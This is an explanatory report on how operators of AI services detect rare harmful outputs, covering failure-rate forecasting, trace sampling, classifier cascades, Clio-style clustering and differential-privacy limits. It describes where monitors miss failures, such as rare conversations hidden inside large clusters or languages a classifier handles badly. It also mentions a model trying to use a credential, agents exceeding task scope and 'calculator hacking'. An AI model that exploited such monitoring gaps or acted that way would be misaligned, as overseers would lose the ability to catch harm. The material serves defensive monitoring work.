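Daily totals reveal a failure sooner when they include fewer false alarms. If the operator charts the number of alerts from its first detector, the count rises from 10,000 to 10,009 a day when the failures begin, and the operator needs about two years and eight months to detect the change. If it charts only the alerts that pass both detectors, and the detectors' errors are independent, the count rises from 10 to 18 a day, and the operator needs only one or two days. The chart shows only that something has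 changed, so someone still has to read the conversations to learn what. The operator may not see so small a group at all if its monitoring tool has an aggregation threshold, a minimum group size below which the tool shows nothing.

These calculations all assume that the normal complaint rate is known and steady. If the operator has to estimate that rate from an equally long period before the update, it needs about 163,000 interactions in each period to detect the rise to 1.1%. More data won't help if the rate drifts, for instance because business users complain less at weekends. The misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues measured often drifted while the same model was in use, but in the quarter of categories that varied most, rates differed more between models than within one. A large jump after a release is therefore better evidence of a real change than a small one, however many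 interactions the operator has counted.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Reading and counting both classify each interaction as either a failure or a success. Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information per query, so an operator can learn about the risk before seeing a failure.

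In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was to reply to a query with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this from the model's token probabilities without generating thousands of answers. They then looked at how the highest probability among the queries grew as they added more.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. Going from the top query in 100 to the top query in 1,000 divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5 again.

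| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 10 million | 16% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. But the worst of ten million queries is forecast to produce the harmful answer about one time in six.

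In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest results instead of two. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, among high scores, the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ follows

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for $\psi$ gives $-(\log n + b)/a$, the score that one query in $n$ should exceed. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow the Gumbel distribution, whose upper end is a straight line when plotted this way.

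From the forecast probabilities, Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is harmful:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If every query had the same failure probability, this would reduce to the capture formula for an operator that reads everything.

#### Measured accuracy

In the misuse experiments, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases overall. The 86% they report for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 is one of the better results.

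The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. An operator could not tell in advance whether its forecast was among that 28%.

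The line-fitting method also underestimated the risk, the error that matters most for safety, in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

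#### Assumptions and follow-up work

The forecasts depend on two main assumptions, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out and tests. The first is that the straight line continues as far as the forecast extends. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. The last row of the made-up example goes beyond that range, since the chat service's ten million queries are 10,000 times the 1,000 in the test.

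The second assumption is that the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum built a case in which this is usually false. A model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the forecast was too low because the line described only the ordinary prompts.

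They found the same problem with real users' prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This result is more worrying than the 34% in the original experiments, where a single set of instructions had generated all the queries about a given substance.

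To make the forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its worst results lie closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The training needs a safeguard because it can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without the safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum have tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

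Angell and colleagues worked on an earlier step, measuring elicitation probabilities. The probability of one particular sentence is a poor proxy for the probability of any harmful answer, because a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. Sampling real answers avoids this problem but takes a great many samples. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each question, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

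Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. It alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version, and corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer one time in 100 and the original would give it one time in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use it.

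Their results also show that rewording a question without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. This makes a representative test set hard to assemble, because one that covers the right topics could still give a badly misleading forecast if its questions are worded differently from those users ask.

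Methods that rely on an unsafe version of the model can also miss failures that this version doesn't produce. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes estimating failure rates by gradually mixing an unsafe model into the original and extrapolating. A commenter objected that if the unsafe model favours the insult "numbskull" and the original sometimes says "buffoon", the extrapolation will track "numbskull" and miss "buffoon". *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model. Its method samples only from the original and repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in a failure. This requires a reliable way to recognise such answers early, and the method uses the model's internal activity to do so.

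Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to a model already in use. The operator would track the highest elicitation probability in its traffic and estimate how much longer the service could run at low risk. New queries would keep updating the forecast, so it would depend less on an old test set. Even conversations that ended harmlessly would help show how close the model was to failing. The operator would need the full text of users' prompts and would have to score each one on arrival or store it to score later.

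## Choosing which interactions to keep and which to read

Software that keeps only some conversations needs a rule for choosing them. It can apply the rule before the model answers, just afterwards, or much later. Web companies have tried all three since Google described its tracing system in 2010. Their measurements come from search engines, shops and file storage, but the designs apply quite directly to AI, as do several of their weaknesses.

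### Deciding when a request arrives

A single Google search could involve thousands of machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's tracing system, which gave each request an identifier that every machine attached to its own records, so that engineers could combine them later. Recording every request slowed searches on one cluster by 16.3% on average, while recording one in 16 slowed them by 2.1%, which was less than the experimental error. Dapper's first production version recorded about one request in 1,024, chosen at random as it arrived, a method that engineers call head sampling.

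Deciding whether to log a request before it runs adds little overhead, because the requests that aren't chosen leave almost no data. But the decision can't favour requests that will fail, because the failure hasn't happened yet. At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, the chat service would keep about 9,800 conversations a day and capture one of its dangerous answers every 102 days on average.

Sigelman and colleagues argue that sampling rarely hides anything important, since a pattern that occurs once in a busy service will occur thousands of times. They had in mind services with tens of thousands of requests a second. At 20,000 a second, a one-in-a-million event happens about 1,700 times a day, and Dapper would capture one or two of them. The chat service averages only 116 conversations a second. Sigelman and colleagues say that operators of services with dozens of requests a second can trace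 every request, and the chat service is much closer to that volume than to Google search's.

Dapper also avoided keeping fragments of traces. In a second round of sampling, it converted each trace's identifier to a number between 0 and 1 and kept only records whose number fell below a cut-off. All records of a request had the same trace identifier, so Dapper kept or discarded the whole trace. An operator of AI agents could do the same with each task's identifier. Using the account's identifier instead would keep every session of the chosen users, which helps detect harm that is visible only across sessions.

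For privacy reasons, Dapper stored no request content unless a developer added it, so its traces were metadata-only records by default.

### Deciding after a request ends

In tail sampling, the software records every request, gathers the pieces of each trace in one place and only then decides which traces to keep. The decision can therefore depend on an error code, a slow response or, for an AI system, the text of the answer.

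In *The Benefit of Hindsight*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a test system of 93 linked services, modelled on those of the Chinese company Alibaba. They labelled a random 1% of requests as "edge cases" after the requests finished, then counted how many complete traces of those requests each method saved, including Hindsight, which they designed themselves.

| Method | Edge cases saved complete | Loss of peak throughput | Peak network use |
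|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Almost none | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | Nearly all at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail sampling in which services wait for each record to go out | About 47 of 60 a second at 6,000 requests a second | 42% | 72 MB/s |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

The central collector could not keep up with ordinary tail sampling. At peak load, 98.8% of traces were missing pieces, and tail sampling saved fewer complete edge cases than random head sampling did.

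This burden would probably be lighter for an AI service. A model takes seconds to write an answer of a few kilobytes, whereas Hindsight's software wrote 2 kilobytes to memory in under 200 nanoseconds. The main burdens of tail sampling for the chat service would be checking every conversation and holding everyone's text during the check.

### Holding data until a trigger fires

Hindsight uses a method called retroactive sampling, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a car's dashboard camera saving the past hour of footage after a jolt. Each machine writes detailed records to its own memory and overwrites the oldest when that fills. When a program detects a symptom such as an error or an unusually slow reply, it fires a trigger. Hindsight then collects the rest of the trace by following pointers that the request left to the machines it visited.

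The trigger has to fire quickly. With one gigabyte of memory on each machine, records stay in memory for about a minute in typical use, but in one heavy test they lasted 5.2 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues cut the memory to 100 megabytes, over 90% of traces were still available after a trigger delay of three seconds, but fewer than 20% were after 6.4 seconds.

Hindsight can also save the requests around the one that fires a trigger. In a test on a file storage system, ten slow requests blocked a queue, and the trigger fired on a different request that was stuck behind them. Because the trigger also saved the ten previous requests, the engineers recovered all ten slow ones, along with some unrelated requests. An AI operator could likewise save a user's earlier sessions when a later one raises an alarm.

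The capture rate of 99–100% in *The Benefit of Hindsight* measures how reliably Hindsight stored requests that had already been flagged. The test system labelled the edge cases and fired the trigger itself, so Hindsight did not have to detect them. Other tests used injected errors and delays, which software can detect easily. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to problems with symptoms that a program can observe soon after the cause. A fluent but dangerous answer has no such symptom unless someone builds a classifier for it.

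### Keeping a compressed trace of every request

Engineers often learn which trace they need only days after the request. On 25 March 2024, analysts at Alibaba wanted particular requests from 21 March, which nobody could have known to save. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 27% of searches for a trace at Alibaba over 30 days returned nothing because sampling had discarded it, even though the company was using both head and tail sampling.

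Mint instead keeps some information about every request. It separates each request's record, or trace, into a pattern that many requests share and the details that vary. It stores each pattern once, with a compact index of the requests that followed it, and saves the details only for traces that look abnormal or took a rare path. This saves a lot of space because many requests to conventional software follow the same patterns. In one Alibaba service, about 147,000 traces from a single hour fitted eight patterns.

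In tests on two open-source systems, with 5% of traces saved in full, Mint used 2.7% of the storage and 4.2% of the network traffic of complete tracing. Huang and colleagues also injected 56 faults and ran three root-cause analysis programs on the saved traces. With the same amount of stored data, the programs averaged about 50% accuracy with Mint and 25% with the other methods, partly because the programs require ordinary traces to compare with the abnormal ones.

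If Mint did not select the trace of the shop's mistaken refund for full storage, an investigator would see that the agent called the refund tool, but the order number would be blank. At Mint's standard precision, the £240 would appear only as an amount between £81 and £243. The customer's question would probably be lost too, because free text rarely fits a shared pattern.

Mint would therefore do little for the chat service, where dangerous and harmless answers both follow the same path of one question and one reply. It might do more for agents, because a skeleton of every task could show that an agent issued a refund without opening the returns policy, while exposing much less about the customer than a full-content record would.

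### Triggers for AI systems

Safety classifiers are the closest AI equivalent of Hindsight's symptom detectors. They can score a conversation within seconds, so the operator could hold the text in memory and discard it if the score is low.

User complaints often arrive too late for a short buffer. A customer may report a wrong answer a week after receiving it, and a buffer that lasts a week is a store with a one-week retention period. Some people also have no reason to complain because the failure gave them what they wanted, such as the user who learned how to make a poison and the shopper who got £240 back for a coat.

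Tool errors are easy to detect and can reveal misbehaviour. When a scanner blocked an OpenAI model's attempt to use a credential, the block could have triggered a recording. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging systems built into an agent's software from those that intercept its traffic at a boundary, such as the gateway to its tools. Interception lets an operator who can't change the agent's code still record tool errors. But a harmful tool call often succeeds, as the refund did.

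Unusual sequences of actions are a fourth possible trigger. Mint already favours rare paths when selecting traces to save in full, and the same approach would pick out an agent that issues a refund before checking the policy.

Evidence from agents suggests that a trigger on unusual actions misses many mistakes. In *Taxi*, a report on a tool for analysing agents' records, Dar (2026) gave four models the same 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws. Each model had to investigate each warning and decide whether it was real. When two models reached opposite verdicts, at least one was wrong, yet their actions were almost as similar as those of models that agreed. The similarity between two models investigating the same warning averaged 0.58, and the difference between pairs that agreed and pairs that disagreed was only 0.022. The runs with the most unusual sequences of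 actions mostly ended in correct verdicts, so the trigger would have saved mainly good work and missed errors of judgement.

Sequences from different agents are also harder to compare. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. A step labelled "search" may be a harmless lookup for one agent and an attempt to find passwords for another.

### Failures that no trigger catches

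With the classifier assumed earlier, which catches 90% of failures, a trigger would save nine of the chat service's ten dangerous answers each day and miss one. The operator can also keep a random sample of the remaining traffic, which might include the missed answer. A 0.1% sample adds about 10,000 conversations a day and captures a missed answer about once in 1,000 days. Over that time it also collects about ten million other conversations, and a reader would still have to recognise the dangerous one.

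A 10% slice would capture a miss about every ten days, but the operator would have to store a million untriggered conversations a day. The operator can do better if the classifier gives a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose 100,000 conversations a day score just below the alarm level, and half of the missed failures are among them. Keeping a random tenth of this group adds 10,000 conversations a day, the same number as the 0.1% slice, but captures a miss about every 20 days, which is 50 times as often.

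The near-miss group doesn't help with failures that the classifier scores as completely harmless. If the classifier handles Welsh badly, it may miss every dangerous answer in Welsh, and its alerts won't reveal the problem. Only the random slice can include those conversations, so an operator has reason to keep both the slice and the near-miss group.

### Estimating a true rate from unequal samples

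A store assembled in this way contains far too many suspicious conversations to represent the service as a whole. The operator can correct for this if it knows each conversation's chance of selection, $\pi_i$. It counts each failure it finds as $1/\pi_i$ failures:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{failures found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

A failure with a one-in-ten chance of being stored counts as ten failures when it is stored, so on average it counts once.

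Suppose that the operator uses its store to estimate how many of the day's conversations contain a wrong drug dose:

| Group | Conversations | Chance of selection | Number kept | Wrong doses found | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Near misses | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Everything else | 9,890,000 | 0.1% | 9,890 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
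| Total | 10 million | | 29,890 | 432 | | 2,700 |

The unweighted estimate from the store is that 1.4% of conversations contain a wrong dose. The weighted estimate is 0.027%, about a fiftieth of that. The weighted data also show that most wrong doses occur in conversations the classifier rates as safe, although that conclusion depends heavily on two records. The 95% confidence interval for the last group's total is about 240 to 7,200.

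For the one-in-a-million failure, weighting gives the right average, but the daily estimates are almost useless for managing a service. With only alerts and a 0.1% sample of the rest, the operator would estimate nine dangerous answers on 999 days out of 1,000 and 1,009 on the remaining day. The average is ten, which is correct.

The method also fails if some conversations have no chance of selection, as when the operator stores only complaints and alerts. The operator must also record the chance of selection at the time, because thresholds and sampling rates change. Google planned for this in Dapper's later sampling scheme, which saved the probability with each trace. If a trace passes two rounds of random selection, the probabilities multiply, so a one-in-1,024 choice followed by a one-in-two choice gives a weight of 2,048.

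### Reading in stages

Keeping a conversation helps only if someone or something reads it. Operators can arrange checks in a cascade, in which a cheap one covers all traffic, a stronger model examines what it flags, and people read what remains. The following prices and detection rates are made up, but they show how the work divides for the chat service:

| Stage | Conversations a day | Cost of each | Cost a day | Share of failures recognised | Failures left of ten |
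|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 10 million | $0.00001 | $100 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Stronger model | 100,000 | $0.001 | $100 | 90% | 8.6 |
| Person | 1,000 | $0.50 | $500 | 90% | 7.7 |

The whole cascade costs $700 a day. Running the stronger model on everything would cost $10,000 a day, not counting human review. Conversations that the cheap check rejects never reach the later stages, so it makes sense to set that check to flag too much. If it flagged 5% of traffic instead of 1%, the stronger model would cost only $400 more a day, but human review would also cost more unless the stronger model rejected nearly all of the additional conversations.

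The lightweight check is difficult to audit by random sampling. If staff read 1,000 random conversations a day from those that the stronger model rejected, they would find a missed failure about once every 100 days. If they read as many from those that the lightweight check rejected, they would find one about once every 54 years. The operator therefore has to test the lightweight check with known failures, which reveals little about kinds that nobody has seen yet.

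#### Probes and classifiers

The first check is often a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model writing the answer. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades back to image recognition in 2001, when a fast first layer rejected most parts of a picture so that slower checks were needed only for the rest. It also cites a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in which a probe followed by a language-model classifier achieved most of the classifier's performance with little more computation than the probe alone.

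Anthropic has tested such a cascade in its own products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems for blocking dangerous requests:

- separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output
- a single classifier for the whole exchange
- a cascade of two exchange classifiers
- a linear probe on all traffic, followed by a combination of the probe and a separate exchange classifier

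The last of these resisted attack best and used computing power most efficiently, and Anthropic judged its refusal rate acceptable.

These results don't include the detection rate an operator needs for the calculation above. Anthropic measured robustness by how many serious vulnerabilities human testers found per thousand attempts. This measures how hard the system is to break, but not what share of harmful conversations it would catch in ordinary traffic. Anthropic's measure of false alarms, the refusal rate on production traffic during the first week, is more directly useful because dangerous requests are so rare that almost all of these refusals are probably mistakes.

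More false alarms get through when the stages make the same mistakes, and Dar's experiment suggests that models from different companies often do. All four models misjudged the same 574 warnings, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about 120. Nearly half of the 574 came from one code repository where the official answers may be wrong. Without that repository, the models still shared 309 errors, compared with an expected 65.

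#### Hierarchical summarisation

A cascade that checks conversations one at a time can miss harm that is spread over many of them. In 2025, Anthropic described using hierarchical summarisation for its computer-use feature, which lets a model use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In this method, a model summarises each interaction and then summarises groups of those summaries, so that people can read a short overview and look into anything suspicious. A hundred sessions that each post one flattering restaurant review would look harmless individually, but an overview could show that they all praised the same restaurant.

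Hierarchical summarisation doesn't save money on the first pass, since a language model has to read every interaction. The first summary can also leave out the details that reveal a rare failure. For example, "the customer asked about a return and the agent issued a refund" omits the purchase date, and later summaries can't restore it. The method is therefore better suited to finding repeated misuse than a single bad answer, unless the model is instructed to look for that specific kind of failure when it writes the first summary.

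### Searching agent records without a model reading each one

Having a language model read a long agent task even once can be expensive. Taxi, the tool Dar built at Rival Research, has two main ways to avoid this. It converts the text of each step to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups steps with similar numbers, and a language model reads only a small sample from each group to name it. Users can also search the full text of every step with ordinary database queries. A newer feature uses small models that answer fixed questions with probabilities, but Dar calls it experimental.

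Dar found the 574 shared errors with one query, and a text search then showed that 265 of them were in a single repository. In real use, the groups revealed a search tool that wrongly reported "no matches", agents that went beyond the scope of their task, and an expired password that affected many runs. Most of these runs did not look like failures when read individually, because the agents worked around the problem and often finished the task.

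Dar says Taxi scales easily to millions of steps, but the largest collection in his report has 87,140, and he gives no timings for grouping them. The experimental models scored 11,760 steps in under five minutes. At that rate, a million steps would take about seven hours. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that claims based on agent logs need supporting evidence, a standard to compare against and a way to validate the result. For failure detection, Taxi so far has supporting evidence but not the other two. Dar describes his five production cases as anecdotal. He did not test how many known failures Taxi would find, or compare it with having a language model read every run.

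All five cases also involved behaviour that recurred across many runs, which is probably what grouping is best at finding. If Taxi divided ten million steps into 30 groups, each would contain about 330,000 on average, and ten dangerous steps would be very hard to notice inside one. For large collections, Taxi can also form the groups from a sample and assign every other step to the nearest one, so a behaviour that is absent from the sample won't get its own group. A database query could still find the ten steps, but only if the user knew what text to search for.

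Taxi is more useful once someone has found a rare failure. The team can write a check for it and attach past runs that are known to have failed. Before testing new runs, Taxi confirms that the check still catches the old ones and reports an error if not. It also marks a check as skipped, not passed, when no runs match its conditions. Both features help the team notice when a check has stopped working, whereas a renamed field can break a dashboard without anyone noticing. They work only if the team keeps the old failed runs, with their full text, for as long as it wants to use the check.

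## Monitoring by totals, clusters and summaries

An operator that can't read ten million conversations a day can still count events across all of them, usually refusals, complaints, tool errors and classifier alerts. These totals take very little storage.

### Setting an alarm on a total

To set an alarm, the operator has to know how much a total varies when nothing is wrong. The chat service's daily complaints average 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 315, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 100,945. If chance were the only source of variation, this alarm would go off falsely about once every two years.

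An operator that tracks 50 totals in each of 20 languages would have 1,000 alarms and more than one false alarm a day. Real totals also drift. If past records show that complaints vary with a standard deviation of 2,000, the alarm has to be set at about 106,000, and it will miss any rise that stays below that level.

A small but lasting rise calls for a different rule. Suppose that an update adds 158 complaints a day, which is half of the original standard deviation. The alarm at 100,945 would take 161 days on average to notice. A cumulative sum finds the change sooner because it adds up small daily excesses:

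$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 100{,}079),$$

where $x_t$ is the number of complaints on day $t$. If the operator raises the alarm when $S_t$ passes about 2,520, false alarms are as rare as before, but the average delay falls to about a month.

If the operator knows exactly what to look for, a counter can track very low rates. Suppose a service counts refunds on orders more than 30 days old and normally sees one every ten days. Two in one day would happen by chance about once every seven months. A fault that caused ten a day, or one per million conversations, would stand out immediately.

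Nobody can build a counter for a failure nobody has thought of. Before Williams and colleagues identified calculator hacking in ChatGPT, there was little reason to count how often the model used its browser to do arithmetic. The model didn't refuse anything and the browser presumably returned no error, so the usual totals would hardly have changed.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio partly to find problems that nobody had thought to count. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system in which language models read conversations and report what large groups of them have in common. Suppose that a man in Leeds asks for help with an email to his landlord about damp. Clio would process his conversation as follows:

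1. **Extracting facets.** A small model reads the whole conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions limit it to two sentences and forbid names and other proper nouns, so the answer might be "write an email to a landlord about damp". Ordinary software extracts simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
2. **Clustering.** As Taxi does with agents' steps, Clio converts each answer to a list of numbers and groups similar ones, using an algorithm called k-means. This might put the man's request with other complaints about housing.
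3. **Applying aggregation thresholds.** Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarising.** A larger model reads 50 random answers from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a short name, such as "Write complaints about rented housing".
5. **Auditing.** Another model scores the description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes it if it could identify a person or a small organisation.

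Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the number of groups, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. They estimate the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for the first step. At those 2024 prices, the chat service would pay about $4,900 a day to cover all its traffic.

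Most of that money pays for a model to read the full text of every conversation, so the company still needs the content even though Clio limits what people see. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, its employees cannot access raw conversations when they use Clio for research. The conversations remain in a restricted environment that a few authorised staff can enter.

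### Accuracy and privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, which had 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to the model's tendency to avoid engaging with such material.

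They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. An error rate of 4% hardly affects a chart of popular topics. But at the same rate, the chat service would produce 400,000 faulty summaries a day, and any of its ten dangerous answers could be in a conversation with a faulty summary.

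These tests measured how well Clio identifies what a conversation is about, but a failure usually concerns what the model did. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures were not validated for questions about the model's behaviour.

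The pilot also showed that such questions can easily go wrong. If a question asks for the problem in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", the model will report a problem in every one. Anthropic removed all the answers to one question from the University of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, the public collection, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

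Tamkin and colleagues had an automated auditor score the data for privacy at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of raw conversations and 1.5% of the individual summaries. All of the final group descriptions scored above 3, which is already an acceptable score. The auditor had been 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples, in which the privacy violations were details such as invented names and addresses.

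### What Clio has found

Clio works best on harm that is hard to see in individual conversations. It once revealed a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that all contained requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also exposed accounts being used to resell access to Claude, and a network that used one elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play.

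Anthropic has also used clustering to check its classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and staff looked for groups where this rating disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Staff could fix these errors without knowing about them in advance, because each affected enough conversations to form a group.

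Unlike the research version, the safety version of Clio omits the aggregation thresholds and the privacy audit, and authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. When a group looks suspicious, designated staff may read the conversations in it. The safety findings are therefore good evidence that clustering helps staff choose which conversations to read, but they don't show that an operator could have found the same abuse with the privacy protections on.

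### Why groups hide a rare failure

A sample of a million conversations contains on average one instance of a one-in-a-million failure. If Clio puts that conversation in a group of its own, any minimum group size above one removes it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

Removing the threshold wouldn't help much, because k-means will usually put an isolated conversation in the nearest large group. Suppose it groups a dangerous answer about poison with 999 harmless conversations about household chemicals. The summarising model reads only 50 of the 1,000 answers, so it has a 5% chance of seeing the dangerous one. Even if it does, it is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the group "rather than reflecting only one or two".

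A larger sample eventually solves the problem if the failures are similar enough to land in the same group. With a minimum of 50 conversations per group, an operator would then need about 63 million conversations, just over six days of the chat service's traffic, to have a 95% chance of collecting enough cases. If half of the failures concern poisons and half concern drug doses, each half needs its own 50.

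Anthropic merges some groups that fall below its size threshold for publication, so a rare failure can end up under a label that mostly describes something else. But when a question has a fixed set of answers, a reader can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, if 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration.

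### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy turns the protection of individuals into a precise limit, which also limits detection. Consider two versions of a day's data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that $D$ includes one more person's conversation. A method $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $O$,

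$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose that the additional conversation is the only failure of the day, and let $O$ be the set of outputs that would make the operator raise an alarm. The left side is the chance of detecting the failure, and $\Pr[M(D')\in O]$ is the chance of a false alarm. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of detection is at most $2.718\times1\%$, or about 2.7%. This limit applies to anything computed from the published output, so a better classifier can't raise it.

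The limit loosens quickly as a failure affects more people, because the factor for $k$ people is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The table compares this limit with a simple private counter, which adds random noise to the number of known failures and raises an alarm when the result passes 3.9. The figures are for a counter that normally stands at zero, and they leave out $\delta$.

| People affected | Highest possible chance of detection | Chance with the noisy counter |
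|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

(From five people on, the limit comes from applying the same inequality to the chance of *no* alarm.)

The chat service could therefore detect ten dangerous answers a day under differential privacy if it had an almost perfect detector and the answers went to ten different people. The detector assumed earlier raises 10,000 false alerts a day, and the ordinary variation in that number would be far larger than the privacy noise. If one person received all ten answers and the guarantee covered everything that person did, the chance of detection would fall back to 2.7%.

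Publishing a count every day also weakens the guarantee. If each count has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the total $\varepsilon$ for someone who uses the service daily could reach 30 after a month.

A much stricter limit applies to detecting failures that nobody has named. If a system publishes labels it discovers in the data, and only one conversation contains a new kind of failure, the label for that failure could not have appeared without that conversation. The false-alarm term is therefore zero, and the chance of publishing the label is at most $\delta$, typically $10^{-5}$, or one in 100,000. With $\varepsilon=1$, ten affected people raise the limit only to about 13%, whereas a counter for a known failure would almost certainly have detected it. With thirteen people, the limit reaches 100% and no longer constrains detection.

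### Urania and provably private insights

Google researchers have built *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system similar to Clio that carries this guarantee. It replaces Clio's ordinary clustering with a differentially private version and selects keywords for each cluster, from which a language model writes a summary. Urania adds random noise to the keyword counts and cluster sizes, according to *SHIP* (2026), which tests a newer method against it. A word that only one user wrote is therefore very unlikely to reach the summary, even if the model that extracted it failed to remove private information.

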